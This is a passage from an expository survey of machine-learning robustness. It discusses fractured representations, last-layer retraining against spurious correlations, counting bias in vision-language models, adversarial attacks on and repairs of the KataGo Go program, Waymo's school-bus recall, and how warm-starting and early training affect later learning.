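The two orbit networks used different features to make similar predictions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs are practically identical for every possible input. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the center and returning the pixel's color. The picture therefore shows the network's complete behavior.

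One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 pictures and chose the ones they liked, and the program made new pictures by randomly changing the networks behind their choices. The networks started small and gradually grew. Users eventually produced a picture of a skull that nobody had set out to make. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent, to copy the picture.

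To compare how the two networks worked, the researchers drew each neuron's output across the whole picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared early and continued through the layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' outputs formed an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only at the final output.

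They also varied individual weights gradually and observed how the picture changed. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the mouth or closed one eye while the rest of the skull stayed intact. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture without any recognizable pattern. Two other pictures, including a butterfly, gave similar results, as did networks with a more standard type of neuron.

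Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's features a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network represents one idea, such as the shape shared by both halves of the skull, in several separate pieces. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. They propose that ordinary training also tends to produce such representations in large models. This could make models worse at cases rare in the training data, because a rule learned in one context might not carry over to another. It could also make learning new things or inventing new concepts harder.

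The skull networks show that data covering every possible input can still leave the representation undetermined. They are not an example of an error that survives more data, because neither network makes any noticeable errors. The cause of the difference between their representations is uncertain. The evolved network inherited features from earlier pictures that people had liked, and people tend to like symmetry. Kumar and colleagues note that when earlier researchers evolved networks toward a fixed target picture, without people choosing along the way, the networks became larger and more complicated than the originals. That suggests aiming directly at a fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

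The cases are also very small. Kumar and colleagues call the pictures a toy domain, and their main comparison relies on judging images by eye. Using the same features for both halves of a skull does little to help a network that draws only one skull, but it might help a network that has to draw thousands of different ones. Kumar and colleagues consider this possible, but say that more examples might instead improve scores while making the features more fractured. In experiments by Uselis and colleagues, training on more combinations of color and shape made the networks' features more orderly, which gives some support to the first possibility.

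### Evidence from large models

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is mainly examples of models that could do a task in one context but not in another. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three tries, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence, again in three tries each.

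Such failures could also come from gaps in the training data or from differences between the tasks. For example, the word task used a grammatical sentence, so replacing one word could make others look wrong. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model could improve by covering more cases while its features remain fractured, so a failure could disappear even if the hypothesis is right. Behavior on familiar tasks therefore cannot confirm or refute the hypothesis, and researchers need to examine the models' features or how the models learn new tasks.

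Later work on language models has measured related kinds of entanglement. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues) uses activity in one layer to estimate how strongly facts are entangled, to predict where editing one fact will cause unintended changes. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found that some language models mix up moral, grammatical and economic value in their behavior and internal features. These results show that entanglement occurs in large models, but not that the models hold several separate versions of one idea. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that training to minimize average loss systematically produces fractured and entangled features, and leaves experiments to future work.

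A closer equivalent of the skull comparison would use two large models that score nearly the same on familiar tasks but differ in how fractured they are. If the hypothesis is right, the less fractured model should need fewer examples to learn a related new task, and changing one of its skills should disturb the others less.

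## When the model has the right information and does not use it

A network can give a wrong answer even when its internal features contain everything needed for the right answer, because the final step from features to answer gives the useful ones too little weight. In the network's outputs, this error looks the same as one caused by missing features, but it is much easier to fix because only the final step has to change.

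### Linear probes and last-layer retraining

To find out what a network's features contain, researchers often use a linear probe. They run labeled examples through the trained network, record the features h₁, …, h_d in one layer, and fit a weighted sum

w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d + b

whose sign gives one of two answers. They leave the network itself unchanged and test the sum on new examples. Compton and colleagues used a classifier of this kind to recover the hospital from the features of disease detectors. Because a probe can only weigh and add features, high accuracy means that the network has already put the information into a simple form. It does not show that the network uses it.

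The last layer of most classifiers is also a weighted sum of features, so a probe trained on the network's own task can replace it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this into a remedy for shortcuts:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data, including the spurious correlation.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
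3. Build a small balanced set from held-out examples by keeping all of the smallest group and drawing equally many from each other group.
4. Fit a new last layer to the frozen features of these examples, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Repeat this with ten random draws and average the weights.
5. Measure the accuracy of each group in the test data and report the lowest.

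The table compares the result with ordinary training and with group DRO, the method that minimizes the loss of the worst group.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Ordinary training, new last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

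Replacing one layer worked about as well as training the whole network with group DRO, and it requires group labels only for the held-out pictures. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points. A drop is expected because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, in which the background and the person's sex do help predict the label. Retraining on the original training pictures worked less well than retraining on held-out ones, probably because the network had already memorized the originals.

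Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but rose to 94% when they put the test birds on plain gray. A network trained only on birds against gray reached 95.5%. The first network had learned features for recognizing the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

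This does not always work. Another test used stacked images like those of Murali and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 as the easy cue. When the cue matched the label in every training picture, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A probe could still recover the core feature well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When 1% of the training pictures contradicted the cue, the probe recovered all three kinds of core feature.

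Retraining the last layer also only partly corrected the reliance on texture. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify an object by its texture when texture and shape disagree, and the standard network chose shape in 21.4% of such cases. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. Most of the increase to 81.4% therefore seems to require different features.

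### Where the useful features come from

If ordinary training already produces good features, methods designed to resist shortcuts may mainly improve how the last layer weighs them. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by replacing the last layer of networks trained with different methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% after ordinary training and 90.6% after group DRO. With new last layers, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six collections of images and text, no specialized method kept an advantage of more than 1 or 2 points over ordinary training. The best group DRO networks also gained almost nothing from a new last layer, which suggests that their original last layers were already close to ideal.

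But the useful features may have come from ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds and which the networks had learned from before they were trained on the biased data. Izmailov and colleagues took a network that had never been trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a last layer to the balanced pictures, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. A larger network that had learned from a bigger version of ImageNet reached 94.0% this way, and training it on Waterbirds added only 0.3 points. Networks that started from random values did much worse. The Waterbirds results therefore show that good features can survive training on biased data, but they are weak evidence that such training creates them.

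Training on the task mattered more for the other image collections. One task was to sort satellite images, which look little like ImageNet photographs, into 62 kinds of land use. After last-layer retraining, the best network classified 50.6% of the images from its worst region correctly. That was a record at the time, but reweighting the features still left a large error.

### When the core feature is noisy

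Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, give a theoretical reason why last-layer retraining can fail. It depends on how noisy the core feature is compared with the spurious one. In the earlier linear example, the right answer was a core feature x plus random variation, and a spurious feature s was the right answer plus noise. If the variation has variance c and the noise has variance v, the best prediction with unlimited data is

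[v / (c + v)] × x + [c / (c + v)] × s

A network with room for only one internal feature will learn this mixture of x and s. Suppose that s is only noise in the new source. Retraining the last layer can rescale the mixture but cannot separate x from s.

How much this matters depends on the two variances. Suppose x has a variance of 4. If c is 0.1 and v is 1, the core feature gets 91% of the weight, and the mean squared error after retraining is 0.11, close to the minimum of 0.10. If c is 1 and v is 0.1, the core feature gets only 9% of the weight, and the error after retraining is 3.86, although a rule that used x alone would have an error of 1. A model that always gave the same answer would have an error of 5, so the retrained model still fails to use most of the useful information.

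Ye and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple two-layer networks that have fewer internal features than inputs. The proof assumes unlimited training data, so more examples from the same source would not help. Waterbirds is a favorable case, because the species determines the label exactly while the background does not match the label 5% of the time. In experiments with stacked images, Ye and colleagues added noise to both features. When the core feature was noisier, training made the network's features less useful for last-layer retraining than they were at the start. Their remedy, freezing some features learned without labels before training the rest, raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points when the noise was large.

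### Counting parts in altered pictures

Vision-language models can make a similar mistake when a picture contradicts what is usually true. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of 91 kinds of animal and a stripe or other element to well-known logos. They also altered flags, chessboards, other game boards, optical illusions and grids of repeated symbols. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly, but their accuracy on the altered pictures averaged 17.05%. Of their answers about the altered pictures, 75.7% would have been correct for the unaltered versions. Their accuracy on the altered animals was only 2.1%.

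The pictures contained enough information to count from. Moondream-2B, a small model trained specifically to count, got 74.4% of the altered animals right, while the much larger GPT-5 got 4.8%. Removing or changing the backgrounds raised the average accuracy of the five original models from 17.05% to 38.1%. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible added just 1.9 points. GPT-4.1 improved from 9.5% to 60.8% on the animals when it was shown a normal example and a five-legged one and told that the next animal had an unusual number of legs, but it could have copied "five" from the example without counting.

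*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more controlled test. It uses 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of one part, such as a car with four wheels and the same car with six. Sixteen models had to choose the right number from four options. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

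The models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. The share was still about 74% when they had to write the number themselves, so the list of options did not create the pattern. The models were more likely to give the usual count when a part was missing than when there was an extra one. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the picture must have triggered the usual answer.

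The human scores somewhat overstate how well one unprepared person would do. Each is based on the majority answer of 25 people, all of whom had passed a practice test in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew that unusual counts were possible. A warning gave the models similar information, but they still averaged only 53.8%.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried this warning and three other changes. They blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which makes the object harder to recognize. They let four of the models reason before answering. They also doubled or tripled the models' attention weights on the pieces of the picture that showed the parts to be counted. Attention weights determine how much a transformer draws on each piece of its input.

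| Change | Models | Accuracy on altered pictures | Share of answers giving the usual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything but the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Warn that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Reason before answering | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| Amplify attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |

The attention result is the most direct evidence that the models had unused visual information, because the method adds nothing to the picture or the question. In the two models examined for this, the counted parts also received 35% and 20% more attention before right answers than before wrong ones. But the gain was only 3.3 points, less than a tenth of the gap between the models and people, whereas reweighting existing features on Waterbirds removed most of the gap between the worst group and the average.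 The researchers also marked the relevant parts by hand and reported the best of 12 settings for each model, chosen on the same pictures used to measure the gain, so 3.3 points is probably an overestimate for any setting fixed in advance.

Some of the remaining errors may come from weak counting. Accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when the right answer was two, but only 20% when it was seven or more. This weakness does not show up on the normal pictures, because a model that recognizes a spider can answer "eight" without counting.

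### How current are these results?

Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off in the main test. The two commercial models they tested, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, are not the strongest that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, scored highest on altered pictures, with 64.6%. Larger models did better in most of the open families, although Vo and colleagues had found that the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models gave the usual answer more often.

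Scores for GPT-5, a 2025 model, vary widely by task. It scored 30.7% on the whole test by Vo and colleagues, but 84.7% on the altered chess positions. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), its accuracy on counting fell from 93.2% on original pictures to 15.1% on altered ones, where 84.5% of its answers gave the number usually expected. On industrial pictures, it scored higher on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

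Newer models may have improved a great deal. GPT-6.2 Astra did well on the easy visual questions in Humanity's First Exam, where few errors came from answering the familiar version of an altered question. But the exam did not compare matched pairs of normal and altered objects, so we can't tell from its results how far the best models of late 2026 have closed the gap between the two.

### When words outweigh faces

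Two parts of the input can also conflict. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 620 video clips in which a speaker's words suggest the wrong feeling, for example because the speaker is being sarcastic. Three open vision-language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters classified the speaker's sentiment as positive or negative, first from the muted video and then from the same video with a transcript. Adding the transcript lowered their accuracy by 46.1 to 53.1 percentage points.

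The way the clips were selected partly explains the size of this drop. Wang and colleagues kept a clip only if most of a panel of four text-only models misread its transcript, so reversing a text-only model's answers gives 94.4% accuracy without any video. Any model that gives the words some weight would do worse on such clips once it has the transcript. On another 280 clips, the words were reliable but a facial expression or gesture was misleading, and models that received the text got 90 to 99% of those right. Relying on the words may therefore be a reasonable rule for most speech, even though it fails on sarcasm.

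The comparison still shows that the models could interpret many of the faces. A separate model, trained to combine text, sound and video, could also interpret cues that it often failed to use. On clips where the words were misleading but the voice or face was not, it was right 17 to 59% of the time, depending on the dataset. When the researchers removed the text, it got 63 to 87% of those clips right. Using language models of different sizes, from 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, made no consistent difference.

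Wang and colleagues then also trained the model to judge each kind of input separately, and they left out examples where those judgments disagreed when training the combined answer. Among the clips that the model solved without text, adding the text caused errors in 30.1%, down from 32.2% before the change. Besides being able to read each kind of input, the model evidently has to learn when to give each one more weight.

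### What it means to have the information

The claim that a model fails to use information it has must mean more than that the information is in its input, which is true whenever the pixels show five legs. The experiments support different versions of this stronger claim.

Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on a small vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision, to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones. The table's first row covers the part of the model that processes the picture, and the second covers the last layer of its language model. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

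| Source of the answer | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the picture features | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe on the last language layer | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that its language component overrides what its visual component has detected. This explanation fits the rectangle results less well, because the model did only moderately better than guessing there too, although nobody has a strong expectation about how many rectangles a picture should contain. Prior knowledge may account for part of the failure, but this model also seems to be poor at turning visual features into a number.

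The probes also had advantages that the model did not. They learned from about 5,600 labeled pictures and chose between only two answers. A probe could also have relied partly on traces of editing if, as in the main test, only the pictures of five-legged animals had gone through an extra editing step. The probe on the last layer averaged the features over all positions in the model's input, whereas a language model produces its next word from the features at the final position. The leg count could therefore be present at the picture's positions without reaching the final one.

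Removing the transcript gives better evidence that a model can use the information it has, because the model itself then gives the right answer, with no change to its parameters and no new classifier. Last-layer retraining falls between removing the transcript and training a new classifier. It shows that a simple rule based on the existing features works, but learning that rule requires balanced examples.

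For the leg-counting model, a more direct test would be to strengthen the pattern that the probe detects at the position where the model forms its answer. If the answer changed from "four" to "five", the model would already have a way to use the count but would be giving it too little weight. If the answer didn't change, the model would still have to learn to use the pattern in its answer, but its picture features could stay as they are.

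## What happens when examples of the failure are added to training

When a system fails in use, engineers usually collect examples of the failure, add them to the training data and retest it. This directly widens coverage and can work very well, as it did when researchers added drawings to CLIP's training data. But the model may learn to handle only examples much like the new ones. Testing it on more examples of the same kind would not reveal this, so a fair test needs kinds of failure that nobody has collected yet.

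### Go programs and rings of stones

Researchers can run such a test in the board game Go, because they can train a new opponent to search for weaknesses that remain after a repair. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

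Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a network to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. When the researchers added a rule against such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture.

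The new attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, although it loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers added positions with such rings to its training, using them to start a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%. By May 2023, the attacker lost all 50 games against a KataGo network that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against that network. The attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, again by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way.

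In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions that had been trained on rings more than twice as much as the May 2023 network. They also tested two other defenses. Every attacker in the table won by capturing rings.

| Program | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
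| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 version had also trained on positions from two of the new attackers, including the one that beat the December 2023 version. The other attacker did not use rings and instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

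In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the repaired KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, each repaired version soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained against. The final attacker still won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits, although it was trained with only about a quarter as much computation. Another attacker, trained only against the final version, won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The rings used in the attacks differed in size, location and the stones inside them. People find these differences subtle and defend against all the rings about equally well.

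Each attacker trained for a long time to exploit one particular network, so these win rates don't measure how often the networks err in ordinary games. The repairs meant that attacks took more compute, but they did not teach KataGo a general rule about rings, at least up to May 2024.

KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional architecture might cause the failure. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighborhoods, so it might learn a local test of whether a group is safe that fails for large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, it played at the level of top professionals, but an attacker trained against it won 78% of games. The original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.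 Convolution is therefore not the only cause, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other architecture would solve the problem.

They suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself may rarely face positions that its own style avoids. They did not test this explanation, since their experiments kept self-play as the main source of practice games. They suggest training methods that may find such strategies automatically, including some that maintain a varied population of opponents. Loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn, could also have contributed, because the defender in the nine-round experiment started from a fully trained network.

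Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending a Go program against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make the program fully robust. Finding the attacks was the main obstacle and took 18 times as much computation as training the defenses. If they are right, the remaining failures are coverage errors, with a very large number of cases missing from the training data. But if self-play prevents the network from learning the general rule, part of the error is framework-level.

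They also write that Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, but the evidence is mostly how the programs play. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which determined whether a ring was closed. A few of KataGo's internal features responded very differently to the two positions, and training on rings changed those same features. The network could therefore tell at least these positions apart, and the mistake may lie partly in how it judged the ring's safety.

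### Robotaxis and school buses

Repairs to a system on public roads are harder to judge, because traffic, routes and reporting can change along with the software. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* describes how, in September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed one of the company's cars driving around a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, which means that other drivers must stop. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported similar incidents.

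NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release from August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo finished installing a fix on all affected cars on 17 November, so that they would no longer prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped. It filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles, and reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

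*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo tested its software on the Austin school district's buses in December, but another of its cars illegally passed a bus on 12 January. By then the district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026).

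These facts do not show whether the fix reduced the rate of violations. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and the period afterward was much longer. If there had been 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in the next eight months of school, most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 20 to 7.5. The number of trips and the effort put into finding violations may also have changed. Citations are an imperfect measure because they depend on enforcement.

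The incident on 12 January also differed from the defect that Waymo had described. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

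The immediate error in this incident was a person's, although the car had needed help with a bus with flashing lights. NHTSA had already asked Waymo in early December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), how remote staff and the software decide whether a car may proceed. The safety board has not determined a probable cause, and the later incidents may have several causes. The recall report describes a change in the cars' priorities and does not mention training on examples of the failure. The case therefore shows that a failure returned after a repair, but not that a network failed to learn from new examples.

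### When repairing one error makes another worse

A repair can also make a model fail on examples it used to get right. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this problem after the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever a player hits one. To study it, they built UrbanCars, the dataset later used to compare 194 vision-language models. Each picture has two cues to the type of car, the background and a nearby object. In training, each cue matches the car 95% of the time, independently of the other, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

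The table compares ordinary training with group DRO, which needs labels for the cues. The first column of figures gives average accuracy on pictures mixed in the same proportions as in the training data.

| Training method | Average | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
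| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, labels for both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

With labels only for the background, accuracy rose by 9.5 points when the background was misleading but fell by 17.3 points when the object was misleading. Labels only for the object had the opposite effect. A developer who tested only the cue that had caused complaints would have considered either repair a success.

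Methods that infer shortcuts from the errors of a briefly trained network had the same problem, because the network learned the two cues at different times. After one pass through the data, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of test pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. One such method, EIIL, therefore found mainly the background shortcut when it used the network trained for one pass. EIIL's accuracy was then 4.2 points below its average when only the background was misleading, and 24.7 points below when only the object was. With two passes, the gaps were 21.5 and 6.8 points, respectively.

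Li and colleagues also found that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, which networks use as a shortcut. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. More web data did not fully remove this shortcut. Carton pictures in the LAION web collection often have watermarks too, and adding one still raised CLIP models' accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points.

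The evidence for trade-offs is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. For example, training on pictures with altered textures made a network rely less on texture, but adding a watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the difference is three pictures.

The last row of the table is Li and colleagues' own remedy. For each known shortcut, they alter the training pictures in a different way, such as swapping the background, and train a separate last layer on each kind of alteration. Another small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture most resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. This does not require labels for the cues in each picture, but someone has to know which cues to alter.

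### Why the trade-off occurs

The name "Whac-A-Mole" suggests that a network relies more on one cue after losing another. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that the second cue can do more damage even if its influence stays the same. The paper calls a cue covered when the training data include enough altered copies that the cue no longer predicts the label. In a simple linear model, the score for the right answer is

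core strength + strengths of uncovered cues that agree − strengths of uncovered cues that mislead

and the model is right when this is positive. For logistic regression with unlimited data, the strength of a cue that is right with probability ρ is ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)). A cue that is right 95% of the time has a strength of about 3, and one that is right 88% of the time has a strength of about 2. Suppose that the core feature has a strength of 2 and that the background and the object each have a strength of 3.

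| Misleading cues | Nothing covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Background | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Object | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Both | −4 | −1 | 2 |

When only the object misleads, the model at first gets the right answer because the background and the core feature together outweigh the object. Covering the background removes its support while the object's strength stays at 3, so the model then gets these examples wrong. The worst score still rises from −4 to −1, so the repair helps the worst group but harms another.

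The UrbanCars results show the same pattern. Both versions of group DRO that used labels for only one cue improved accuracy when both cues were misleading. The linear model also predicts that once the background is fully covered, a misleading background should not reduce accuracy any further. In Li and colleagues' experiments, another method that used only background labels came close to this prediction, with an accuracy of 67.7% when only the object was misleading and 69.5% when both cues were.

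Alavi tested the prediction on a neural network trained to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added cues. Covering one more cue significantly changed accuracy in 72.5% of cases, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. Accuracy on the group of pictures where the network did worst rose from zero with no cues covered to 70.9% with all four covered.

### When the repair works

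The linear model gets every group right if the core feature is stronger than all the uncovered cues combined, so the added examples don't have to cover every shortcut. In the example, covering only one of the two cues is not enough, because the core feature has a strength of 2 and the remaining cue has a strength of 3.

The altered copies must also have the right label. If an image editor accidentally turns a waterbird into a landbird but the label stays "waterbird", the picture teaches the model to ignore the bird. Automatic checkers sometimes accept such edits, and Alavi calculates how many the linear model can be trained on and still get every group right. The limit is about 4% of the accepted edits if the core feature is right 99% of the time and one uncovered cue is right 95% of the time. It rises to 50% if every cue is covered.

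Bad edits can also reduce the accuracy of real networks. In a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue, covering only the background gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%. When 5% of the accepted edits changed the bird but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4%. Alavi recommends checking a random sample of each kind of edit by hand, and penalizing large weights instead of training until the network fits every example. In simulations where only half of the training examples were edited, the covered cues still had some influence.

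On UrbanCars, this approach raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO with labels for both cues. But it used exact edits, which replaced the background or the object using the same method the dataset's builders had used to combine them. When AI tools proposed and made the edits, worst-group accuracy averaged 72.0%. Their edits rarely damaged the main object but often left the cue in place. On CelebA, where the cue is the person's sex, training with the generated edits gave 42.8%, slightly worse than the 44.8% from ordinary training.

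Covering known cues did not protect the network against other cues. When Alavi added eight cues to the cat and dog pictures and covered only four, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where only the uncovered cues were misleading. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of these pictures and rose in none.

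## When a trained network stops revising its features

KataGo's developers added ring positions to the training of a network that already played better than any person. A network that has already been trained starts from features that suited its earlier data, so it may learn less from new examples than an untrained network would. Researchers test for this by comparing networks that received the same data in different orders.

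### Half the data first

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) split datasets of small images into random halves. They trained a "warm-started" network on one half until it stopped improving, then continued training it on both halves. A second network started with random weights and trained on both halves from the start. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet image networks and logistic regression on held-out images.

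| Pictures and model | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object, ResNet | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| 100 kinds of object, ResNet | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| House numbers, ResNet | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| 10 kinds of object, logistic regression | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Both ResNets fitted the training pictures of the 10 kinds of object perfectly. By the end, both had trained on the same pictures from the same source, so neither a shortage of examples nor a missing kind of case can explain the gap. The gap is a framework-level error caused by the training procedure. Logistic regression largely avoids this error because its loss has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point.

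When Ash and Adams supplied the pictures 1,000 at a time, the gap widened as more data arrived. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but they in effect retrained the networks from scratch. Training took about as long as it did for fresh networks, and the final weights bore little relation to the starting ones.

A cheaper remedy, called shrink and perturb, resets each weight θ before every new round of training:

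θ ← λθ + a little random noise, with λ between 0 and 1

A warm-started network already fits the old examples, so nearly all of its gradient comes from the new ones. Shrinking the weights makes its predictions on the old examples less confident, so old and new examples contribute more evenly to the gradient. This closed most of the gap with networks trained from scratch, and training was still faster.

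### Blurred pictures early in training

Early training can do lasting harm if the first data lack something that the later data contain. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks on blurred pictures and then on the sharp originals for another 160 passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times as high as in networks trained without blur, and more training on sharp pictures did not repair the damage. Blur lasting 40 passes did the most harm around pass 30 and little or none late in training.

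Networks that started with other defects, such as upside-down pictures or shuffled labels, soon recovered. Random noise in place of the pictures did less harm than blur, even though noise contains no information about the objects. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur is worse because it teaches the network that pictures have no fine detail.

Researchers measured how much a small change in each weight would alter the network's output, a quantity called Fisher information. In networks trained on blurred pictures, Fisher information was concentrated in the top layer. It moved to the middle layers, which can process finer detail, if the blur ended early, but stayed in the top layer if the blur ended late. These measurements fit the idea that the division of work among the network's layers had become fixed, but they do not prove that this caused the errors.

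### Too much weight on early experience

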